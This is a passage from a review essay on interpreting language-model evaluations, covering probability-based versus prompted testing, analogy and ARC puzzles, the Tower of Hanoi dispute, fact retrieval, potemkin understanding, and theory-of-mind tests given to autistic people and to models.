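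Those models are now old, and in larger ones the advantage has reversed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Those below 70 billion did better when tested by their probabilities, and the larger ones did better when asked. Both methods were accurate overall, but they often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was about 0.25. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues think the two methods draw on different knowledge. If they are right, a model's low score when asked can reflect a real gap in what it can judge, rather than just noise in measuring its probabilities.

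Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a case in which testing by probabilities adds the extra demand. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", a speaker can answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" but not "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Pasternak tested 17 models on 282 such pairs, marking the stress with capitals, bold type and other common devices. Every model beat chance when tested by probabilities, but the best score, 95.3%, came from asking Gemma 4 31B to choose between the two sentences.

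Pasternak's explanation was that models seldom write a word in capitals or bold without a reason, which distorts the probabilities but matters less when the model only has to choose. If so, stranger markings should distort the probabilities more. Pasternak replaced the usual markings with random symbols, as in `$:#swam#:$`, and the probability scores fell further. Choosing was now significantly better in twelve cases, up from five. Pasternak also tested the models without the context that makes one sentence better than the other. Larger models still scored slightly above chance, so a few pairs could be answered from the sentences alone, but the scores with context were much higher.

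This diagnosis is fair because it led to a prediction that could have failed, and the control shows that a model that ignored the context would do badly. It also means evaluators can't treat probabilities as the undemanding method for every model and every kind of sentence.

### Nested sentences

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) measured probabilities, and the models it tested still failed on some sentences. The models were four versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In "The keys that the man holds are red", "holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". The researchers compared the probabilities of the right and wrong forms of each verb, and the largest model was nearly perfect on sentences like this.

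Lakretz and colleagues then added three words to the inner clause, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". With this mix of plural and singular nouns, all four models preferred the incorrect "hold" to "holds" more than half the time. In the group's earlier experiment in Italian, people also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but did better than chance. The researchers concluded that the models were poor at recursion, the nesting of one structure inside another of the same kind.

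Only the people had received training and feedback, so Andrew Lampinen made the comparison fairer by giving the models a few examples. According to Millière and Rathkopf, LLMs then matched or beat people even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. Millière adds that people may also need some experience before they do well on the hardest sentences. People scored 47.1% on centre embedding in Dentella's experiment, which also suggests this, although their task was to judge whole sentences rather than choose a verb.

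It is hard to say whether the models had the ability before they saw the examples, because examples can teach a skill as well as explain a task. A handful of sentences cannot teach a model English, but they might teach it a shortcut, such as matching the inner verb to the second noun. An evaluator could check with test sentences that have one more level of nesting than the examples, where the shortcut would lead to the wrong verb. The same doubt applies to the people, since feedback could have taught them a shortcut too.

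### Letter-string analogies

If a b c changes to a b d, what should i j k change to? Most people would say i j l. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat the average person on puzzles like this. Critics suspected that the model had seen many similar puzzles in training, so they changed the alphabet. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), used an artificial alphabet and also moved the last letter two places instead of one. Lewis and Mitchell, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), shuffled between 2 and 20 letters of the ordinary alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols.

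Here is an invented example in which b and u have swapped places. The prompt gives the new alphabet and then the puzzle:

a u c d e f g h i j k l m n o p q r s t b v w x y z

a u c → a u d

s t b → ?

In this alphabet d still follows c, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after b is now v, which makes the answer s t v. A system that reverts to the ordinary alphabet will answer s t c. In the two-place version, a u c changes to a u e, so the answer is s t w.

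The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that people generally coped with the new alphabets, but GPT models had more trouble with them than with the ordinary one. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that the most common kind of mistake people made, 38.59% of the total, was to follow an alternative rule. For instance, someone who answers s t d may have decided that the last letter always becomes d. That answer is consistent but counts as an error, so part of the task is guessing which rule the experimenter prefers.

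*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), a reply by Webb and colleagues, argues that GPT-4 had trouble with counting, not analogies. To find the letter two places after b, a model has to locate b in an unfamiliar list and step along it. GPT-4 performed roughly as well as humans when it could write and run code to do the counting, and significantly worse when it could not.

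Counting is a separate skill from seeing an analogy, and removing the need to count raised the score, so the counting explanation meets Millière and Rathkopf's two conditions. However, a model that can run code might use the code for more than counting. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet. Trouble with counting is therefore a good explanation for failures on two-place puzzles but a weaker one for one-place puzzles.

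The counting explanation does not readily explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used grids of digits with one blank square, similar to Raven's items. Moving the blank from the bottom right corner to another square made little difference to people's performance but hurt the models'. This may also be an auxiliary demand, since a model that continues text from left to right has an obvious way to fill the last square, but that explanation needs its own evidence. The counting explanation could be tested by printing each letter's number beside it in the prompt, which would remove most of the counting without giving the model a programming language. If the explanation is right, scores on the two-place puzzles should rise.

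The GPT-3 and GPT-4 results are also dated. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small recent models largely solved the ordinary one-place puzzle after two examples. They had more difficulty going backwards, from b c d to a c d. On these puzzles, one of the two, a Gemma model, got the changed letter right 23.6% of the time and the unchanged last letter right every time. Trouble with counting is unlikely to explain this, because the step is only one place in the normal alphabet. The models may have trouble recalling in one direction what they learned in the other, which also happens with facts.

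### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that the researchers could make larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never go on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks.

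On small puzzles, the reasoning models had no advantage over ordinary LLMs. They outperformed ordinary LLMs on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds failed completely on large ones. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues took the failure on large puzzles as evidence of a basic limit in how such models reason.

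In a comment called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude as an author, Alex Lawsen objected that the models had run out of room to write their answers and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Lawsen later said that the comment had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but both objections deserve an answer.

A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The table assumes that a model needs ten tokens to write each move. The last two columns give the chance of getting every move right if the model makes independent mistakes at a constant rate.

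| Disks | Moves | Tokens | All correct at 99.9% per move | All correct at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | less than 0.01% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% | almost 0% |

The models could write up to 64,000 tokens. On these assumptions, that limit is too small for a full answer with 13 disks but not with 10, where accuracy had already fallen to about zero. The limit therefore cannot explain the collapse on its own, even after allowing for the tokens the models used for their working.

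The last two columns suggest a better defence. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if every move was, so a model that knew the method and got 99% of its moves right would almost never finish ten disks. A small, steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse. Length is an auxiliary demand if the test is meant to measure whether a model can work out a method, since a slip on move 600 is then irrelevant, but not if it is meant to measure whether the model can reliably carry out a long procedure, which requires avoiding such slips.

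Lawsen's comment also reported that models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks. This avoids the need for a long answer, but it is a poor replacement test because the program appears in many textbooks and a model could reproduce it from memory. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues split a puzzle with 20 disks into single moves, asked an LLM for each move several times and chose among the answers by vote. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This is strong evidence that an LLM can carry out the steps, but not that it can discover them or solve the whole puzzle alone, because the prompts supplied the strategy and ordinary software kept track of the votes.

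The objection about the river puzzles was correct. With a boat that holds three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, so no system should lose marks for failing to find one. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves, although it could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31. The three-pair puzzle has a solution short enough to write out, so that failure must have another cause. Unfamiliarity might explain it, since the Tower of Hanoi is a much more common exercise.

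Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues retested models on both puzzles later in 2025. After the researchers removed the impossible river crossings, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. Large crossings can follow a simple repeating pattern, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still struggled at around eight disks, even when they could give the solution in stages. The original experiment therefore underestimated the models on river crossings but found a real weakness on the Tower of Hanoi.

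### Facts that models hold but cannot retrieve

A model that answers a factual question wrongly may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a Google Research study, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

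Calderon and colleagues tested whether a model had encoded a fact by giving it the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. In one task the model continued the text, and in the other it answered a question about the text, both without writing any reasoning first. The researchers then asked four questions about the fact without the text. For example, two asked where Oasis first played, in different words, and two asked which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model did each task and answered each question eight times. The researchers count a fact as encoded if the model is right more than half the time on at least one of the two tasks with the text, and as known if it is right more than half the time on all four questions.

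GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. The strongest models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without written reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones.

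Part of the difference between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, because passing one test out of two is easier than passing four out of four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, it would pass at least one of two 99% of the time but all four only 66% of the time, which is about as large as the gap in the study. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the definitions probably explain less than this. A better measure is GPT-5's performance on the two questions that follow the order of the Wikipedia text, where it recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts and still failed to recall about 17%.

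Researchers have known for some years that models which learn "A is B" often cannot go from B to A. GPT-5 recalled 74% of the answers to questions reversed in this way. But when Calderon and colleagues offered a choice of answers, the reversed questions were no harder than the others. The models could pick out the band that matched a venue even when they could not name it unaided. Many researchers had assumed that models failed reversed questions because they had not learned the connection in that direction.

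The effect of written reasoning is the best evidence that retrieval was the problem. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. If reasoning mainly helped models to guess, it should have helped similarly with both. A fair diagnosis needs this kind of control, which here showed that reasoning helped mostly where separate evidence suggested the models had the knowledge. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning improved recall without adding new facts, by strengthening correct answers that the model already produced, but rarely.

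Hints are harder to interpret because they can also help a model that is only guessing. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that supplying only the first token of the right answer corrected a large share of errors across 16 models and seven languages. But that token also rules out most wrong answers, so the study included a control to separate recognition from the information in the hint. It found that models could recognise the right beginning of an answer but rarely came up with it themselves.

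*The Cost of Compression* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that a model may store a fact only partly. If a model has B bits of memory for M unrelated facts, each with K equally likely answers, it cannot recall them all perfectly when

B / M < log₂ K

With 1,024 possible answers, for example, each fact needs 10 bits. A model with only 8 bits per fact could narrow the answer down to about four candidates, and a hint or a paragraph of context might identify the right one. Under Calderon and colleagues' test, the fact would count as encoded, even though part of the answer came from the prompt. Real facts are related, so the formula does not apply to them exactly. Written reasoning brings in no outside information, so the facts it recovers were probably already in the model, either directly or through related facts. The 11% to 12% of facts that were still not recovered could be stored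 but inaccessible, or only partly stored.

A developer deciding whether to add more data needs to know what the model learned in training, and for that purpose retrieval is an auxiliary demand. But someone who asks which band first played at the Boardwalk needs the model to retrieve the answer, so for that person a model that can't retrieve it has failed.

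## Experiments in which unfamiliar material exposes weak understanding

Evaluators who suspect that a high score depends on familiar material can test the same ability on material the model has not seen. If the score stays high, the model probably has a general method. If it falls, the earlier success may have come from memory or a shortcut, but the new version may also be harder in some other way. Most disputes about these experiments are about whether the new version is harder.

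### Defining a concept and using it

Someone who can say that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables can usually also recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why an examiner can rely on this connection when testing people and why it may fail with an LLM.

They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant statement or example as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. An examiner can't check a student's f on every possible poem, but doesn't have to, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the pattern is five, eight and five will get every haiku wrong in the same way. The examiner therefore needs only a small set of questions S, called a keystone, that nobody with a mistaken idea would answer entirely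 correctly:

if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

This guarantee covers only human interpretations. If an LLM can be wrong in ways that people never are, it might answer every question in S correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that are supposed to have hidden the lack of real ones. An invented example shows how it works:

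| Interpretation of "haiku" | States the pattern | Judges a 5-7-5 poem | Judges a 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | right | right | right |
| Believes the pattern is 5-8-5 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Believes any three-line poem counts | wrong | right | wrong |
| Recites the pattern but can't apply it | right | right | wrong |

Asking for the pattern is enough to find out who understands haikus only if the fourth interpretation never occurs.

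To look for the fourth kind, the researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define each one, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models also had to judge whether an example fitted the concept, write an example that met extra conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

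Models that had defined a concept correctly still failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also misjudged about 28% of the examples. The published rate for judging examples is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers so that guessing would score 1.

These failures reveal a non-human kind of misunderstanding only if people who can correctly define a concept can always use it, which is doubtful. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player has a reason to change alone, but cannot construct a game that has a particular one. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that we may not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we have seen the student apply it. They did not test a human comparison group on the tasks, and argued that the tasks were not too hard by showing selected mistakes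 that a person who understood the concept would not make. Without human scores, an evaluator could easily hold the models to a standard that many people would not meet.

The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and several correct judgements. Models that passed it were only modestly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly, which was required to count as understanding the concept. But a model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

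Some writing tasks included auxiliary demands, which are requirements beyond understanding the concept. One game theory prompt asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can gain without another losing. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory writing task whose concept they had defined correctly. On the psychological biases, where the prompts required no arithmetic of this kind, the seven models failed between 0% and 27% of the writing tasks. A model could therefore know what a concept means but fail the task because it could not satisfy several numerical conditions at once.

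In another experiment, which needed no human scoring, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept. They then showed each model its own answers in a new conversation and asked it which were which. GPT-4o's classifications contradicted its original answers about 32% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a stable grasp of the concepts. The researchers conclude that the models' ideas are incoherent as well as mistaken.

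That conclusion fits some models much better than others. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, contradicted itself only about 2% of the time, and never about psychological biases. Yet when asked whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias, it disagreed with the majority vote of three psychologists about 41% of the time. R1 may have had a consistent but mistaken idea of the biases, or some of the posts may have been debatable.

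In another automated test, models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had already answered correctly. They later graded their new answers, along with deliberately altered versions. About 31% of the grades were not what they should have been. The researchers treat this as a minimum rate of misunderstanding, because a model can also approve its own mistakes. But an arithmetic slip would also count as misunderstanding, so the true rate could be lower.

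### Visual puzzles as text and as images

One way to learn how a model earned its score is to ask for its reasoning as well as its answers. Beger, Yi and colleagues did this in the study Mitchell co-wrote, using puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour.

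Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a simpler set with 480 test grids organised around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the finished grid and the rule in words. They then classed each rule as intended by the puzzle's designers, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. When four team members classed a sample independently, pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average.

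In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent digits, sort them and return the second smallest. This gave the right colour only because of how the designers had happened to number the colours.

The next table gives the results when the models could also run Python code. The figures for intended rules in the text version are calculated from the paper's percentages for correct and incorrect grids.

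| | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

With text, o3's score was slightly above the human average of 73%, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid, and o3's score without Python was 5.6%. Scores alone would therefore have overstated o3's understanding with text and understated it with images.

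Claude is an exception to the first half of that finding. It stated the intended rule about as often as o3 did in the text version, although it scored 20 points lower. It got some puzzles right for the wrong reason and about as many wrong despite having the right rule, so its score was close to the share of puzzles for which it stated the intended rule.

These results cast doubt on an older one. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported that a version of GPT-4 that accepts images did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version, and presented this as further evidence of a large gap in abstract reasoning between people and AI. Part of that gap may have come from the model's trouble reading the grids.

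A model's stated rule might not be the one it used, but Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. The comparison with people is less secure because the researchers had people's rules only for correct grids and could not classify 19% of those. People also saw pictures, and might have used similar shortcuts if they had worked from digits. According to the paper, nobody has tested this.

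Millière and Rathkopf would say that a model's unintended rule is acceptable, even if unfamiliar, as long as it is general. Claude's rule for the middle colour was not general, because renumbering the colours could change the answer.

### Rewriting known problems

Evaluators can test for contamination, and for shortcuts that depend on how a problem is written, by keeping the structure of a known problem and changing details that shouldn't matter, such as its notation. Researchers have shuffled the alphabet in letter-string analogies and used GSM-Symbolic, a set of templates, to generate variants of school mathematics problems. According to the summary of this work in *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), small variations were enough to make models fail.

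In a preliminary experiment on the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, the Santa Fe ConceptARC team replaced each digit with a symbol and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. For example, the row 0 3 0 became ! @ !. The team tested GPT-5.2 twice on each version, and also on the harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

| Puzzles | Run | Digits | Symbols | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | first | 77.2% | 63.2% | 14.0 |
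| ARC-AGI-1 | second | 80.8% | 67.1% | 13.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | first | 22.5% | 16.8% | 5.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | second | 23.5% | 13.5% | 10.0 |

Beger and colleagues concluded that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the usual digits. GPT-5.2 still solved about two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols, so it had learned much more than a set of answers. The notation may also have contributed to the drop, since rows of punctuation are an unusual way to write a grid and the model may divide them into tokens less conveniently than digits. An evaluator could check this by keeping the digits and changing only which colour each one represents. That would disrupt memorised answers and shortcuts based on the numbering, but leave the notation just as easy to read.

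A model can't have already seen the answers to newly written puzzles. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates puzzles by combining a scene, a way of selecting objects and an action to perform on them. They used it to produce 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each ConceptARC concept, and reviewed them all by hand. Eight open-weight models averaged 54% on the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023, and 31% on the new ones.

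It is unclear how much of this 23-point drop comes from contamination, because the new puzzles may be harder. The models ranked in a similar order on both sets, as one would expect if the new puzzles were harder for all of them. Both explanations could apply to the counting puzzles. In the original set, the answer is usually a simple bar, and o3, Gemini and Claude all did better than people on these puzzles. In the new set, the solver must draw the count as coloured stripes on top of the original grid, which is both less familiar and more complicated. The best of the eight models, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 33% on counting, compared with 63% overall. Giving both sets to the same people would show how much harder the new one is.

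Mondorf and colleagues also tested each rule on ten grids, compared with three in ConceptARC. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. It may have learned a partial rule that worked on some grids, or had the right rule and sometimes misapplied it. A much smaller network that the team trained only on these puzzles provides some evidence for partial rules. It solved all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles with three examples of each rule, and for 58% with 24 examples. Three examples were apparently too few for that network to find the general rule, though a large pre-trained model may learn differently.

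*PotARCin* repeats the comparison between defining and using with ARC puzzles and five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 400 public puzzles, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge five examples, create a new one, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five of these tasks on only 21% to 58%.

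Some of that drop is inevitable, because passing five tasks is harder than passing one. The models passed all five more often than their scores on the separate tasks would predict if the results were independent.

Beger and colleagues therefore looked for contradictions. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time. They call this direct evidence of a potemkin-like failure. But a fully correct program would never agree with a wrong answer, so the comparison almost guarantees low agreement. The result does show that the models could express a rule as code and then fail to follow it in a separate conversation, where they no longer had the code. People make this kind of mistake too, such as when they know how to do long division but still get a sum wrong.

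A smaller experiment in the same paper separates inconsistency from a narrow grasp of the rule. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had already passed all five tasks. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tasks once more, and in 20.2% when given a single task five times. Changing the task therefore exposed a few more failures, but most of them would have appeared if the model had repeated the same task.

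The team also wrote 50 new puzzles by hand, and the five models passed all five tasks on only 1% to 8% of them. But the researchers think the new puzzles are harder than the public ones, and they kept any puzzle that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve. They also ran most of the models with little written reasoning. Drops on rewritten and new material persist in models released in 2026, although developers have since released stronger ones. The experiments so far don't show how much of each drop comes from unfamiliarity.

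### Getting easy questions right every time

If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, models should struggle even with easy new questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from several companies on 544 newly written questions, which researchers at Google designed so that most people could answer them. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

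*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes 136 families of four questions, each with an original and three variations that change things like the wording, objects or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt and succeeded at least once in every family. But on average, they succeeded every time in 85.8% of families. The highest figure was 92.4%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

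For the best models, the gap is about what their single-attempt scores would lead one to expect. If a model has an independent 97% chance of answering each of four questions correctly, the chance that it answers all four correctly is

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

So a 3% error rate is enough to produce most of the gap, without any special weakness on the variations. Reliability still matters a great deal, because a company that automates a thousand-step task has to find and correct about thirty mistakes.

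The error rates don't represent easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted the failures to be shocking, and began by collecting embarrassing mistakes that people had posted on social media. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses. People also make careless mistakes on questions like these, and would need to take the same test repeatedly for a fair comparison with the models.

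The results are evidence against a simple familiarity explanation. The best models answered nearly all of the new questions, and 73% of the wrong answers across the whole exam involved visual perception. Extra written reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. When a model miscounts mugs in a picture, the mistake may therefore reflect its visual perception more than its understanding of numbers, as in the image version of ConceptARC.

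### Problems nobody had solved

A stronger test of the familiarity explanation is a problem whose answer did not exist when the model was trained. In 2026 AI passed tests of this kind in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues cite, as an example of recent progress, a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge reported that year. The hypothesis extends an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the formalisation is in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They also cite formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions.

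No model could have memorised these results from its training data, because nobody had written them down. Fluent writing could not have helped either, since Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before. A system that relied only on stored answers would have almost no chance of producing such a proof, so a single success is much stronger evidence of general ability than a high score on public puzzles.

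The models probably combined known techniques, but mathematicians also build proofs this way, and choosing and combining techniques is a large part of the skill. A better defense of the familiarity explanation is that the proofs show what AI can achieve at its best. The public doesn't see all the failed attempts, so we can't tell from the proofs how often a model would succeed on an open problem. Human experts may also deserve part of the credit if they chose the problem or guided the search. A system can produce a historic proof and still miscount coffee mugs, so one result doesn't invalidate the other.

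AI has shown less originality in research that depends on experiments. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a research task without internet access. In the company's earlier experiments, models had struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they focused too much on code changes that others had already proposed.

The models differed greatly in how they chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted noisy results. But none produced a fundamentally new method, and the ideas that worked best resembled published ones.

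This result fits the view that models depend on familiar ideas. But most human researchers also improve on published methods without inventing fundamentally new ones, so only a comparison with people on the same task could show that the models are less original.

The contrast with mathematics may have more to do with feedback than with unfamiliarity. A model working on a proof can find out exactly which step fails, often within seconds, and developers can use the same checks to train it. Experimental results can be noisy, so a small improvement may be due to chance. Evaluators could test this explanation by asking models to invent methods for an unfamiliar problem where a program can score each attempt exactly and with little compute. If unfamiliarity is the main obstacle, the models should still struggle.

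## Theory of mind tests given to autistic people and to language models

Psychologists designed the best-known theory of mind tests for use with children, and designed several of these tests specifically to study autism. Researchers now give the same tests to LLMs, sometimes word for word, and compare the scores with those of autistic and non-autistic people. The comparison is informative only if people and models pass or fail for the same reasons, which is doubtful.

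### How the tests work

In a false-belief test, the subject predicts what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do. The most famous is the marble test of 1985, but two years earlier Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner had told children a similar story about a boy whose mother moves his chocolate while he is out. None of the three- and four-year-olds expected the boy to look for it in its original place, while 86% of those aged six to nine did, according to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026).

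In 2023 Sean Trott and colleagues published 12 such stories for testing both people and LLMs. In one, Ed comes home, puts his keys in the hall and leaves his bag in the study. Seana then moves the keys to the study without Ed seeing. The test-taker completes the sentence "Ed goes to get the keys from the ...". The right answer is "hall", because Ed doesn't know about the move. In the true-belief version, Ed watches Seana move the keys, so the right answer is "study". A good test needs both versions, because a test-taker given only the first could get full marks by always naming the place where the object started.

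The faux pas test is harder. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of the test's stories, in which Helen's husband is planning a surprise party for her and has asked her friend Sarah to keep it secret. While Helen is visiting, Sarah spills coffee on a new dress and says she was going to wear it to Helen's party. The examiner asks whether anyone said something awkward, who said it, why it was awkward, why they said it, and whether Sarah remembered that the party was a surprise. The expected answer to the last question is that she did not, although this isn't stated in the story. Ten of the 20 stories contain no faux pas, which catches people who see one in every story.

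### Whether the tests work for autistic people

Both tests require a good deal of language skill. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, cite research in which children's understanding of spoken language predicted nearly half the variation in their false-belief scores. In another study, vocabulary predicted nearly three-quarters of it. Vocabulary can also predict the scores better than whether a child is autistic. Deaf children and children with language impairments often fail false-belief tests too. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* raises the possibility that deaf children's faux pas scores also reflect how well they understood complex written stories.

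Gernsbacher and Yergeau also found that several famous results shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments. In a 1986 study, autistic children had trouble putting four pictures in order when the story depended on what a character knew. In one story, for example, a girl doesn't see a boy take her teddy bear. The gap between autistic and non-autistic children was 1.71 standard deviations, but when four other teams repeated the experiment, the combined gap was 0.04. For Strange Stories, a test that asks why a character said something that wasn't literally true, the gap fell from 1.70 to 0.23.

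Gernsbacher and Yergeau count the Strange Stories result as a failure to replicate because its 99.9% confidence interval, from −0.479 to 0.021, includes zero. The usual 95% interval is much narrower and, by the standard approximation, would run from about −0.38 to −0.08, which excludes zero. The replications therefore do suggest a difference, though only about a seventh as large as the original.

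The strongest argument against these tests is that their results don't agree with each other, a problem that doesn't depend on comparing autistic and non-autistic people. Two tests of the same ability should rank people in roughly the same order. But across 27 samples, the average correlation between Strange Stories and Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which people match photographs of eyes to words for emotions, was only 0.089. Since a person's score on one test barely predicts their score on the other, at least one of the tests must measure something other than a general theory of mind, or measure it very badly.

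In *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2023) argues that theory of mind tests can't support the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. If the tests do measure theory of mind, the autistic people who pass them refute the claim. Four of 20 autistic children passed in a 1985 study, and about 90% did in one later study. If the tests don't measure it, failing them is no evidence for the claim. Some researchers have suggested that autistic people who pass must have "hacked out" the answer with some other strategy. LaCroix objects that nobody says this about non-autistic people who pass, and that no result could count against a theory defended in this way.

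This is a good argument against the claim that all autistic people lack a theory of mind, which Baron-Cohen repeatedly made, calling mindblindness "universal". But it does not refute the claim that autistic people find reasoning about mental states harder on average. *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, a reply to Gernsbacher and Yergeau on a site critical of facilitated communication, says that most researchers mean some degree of deficit.

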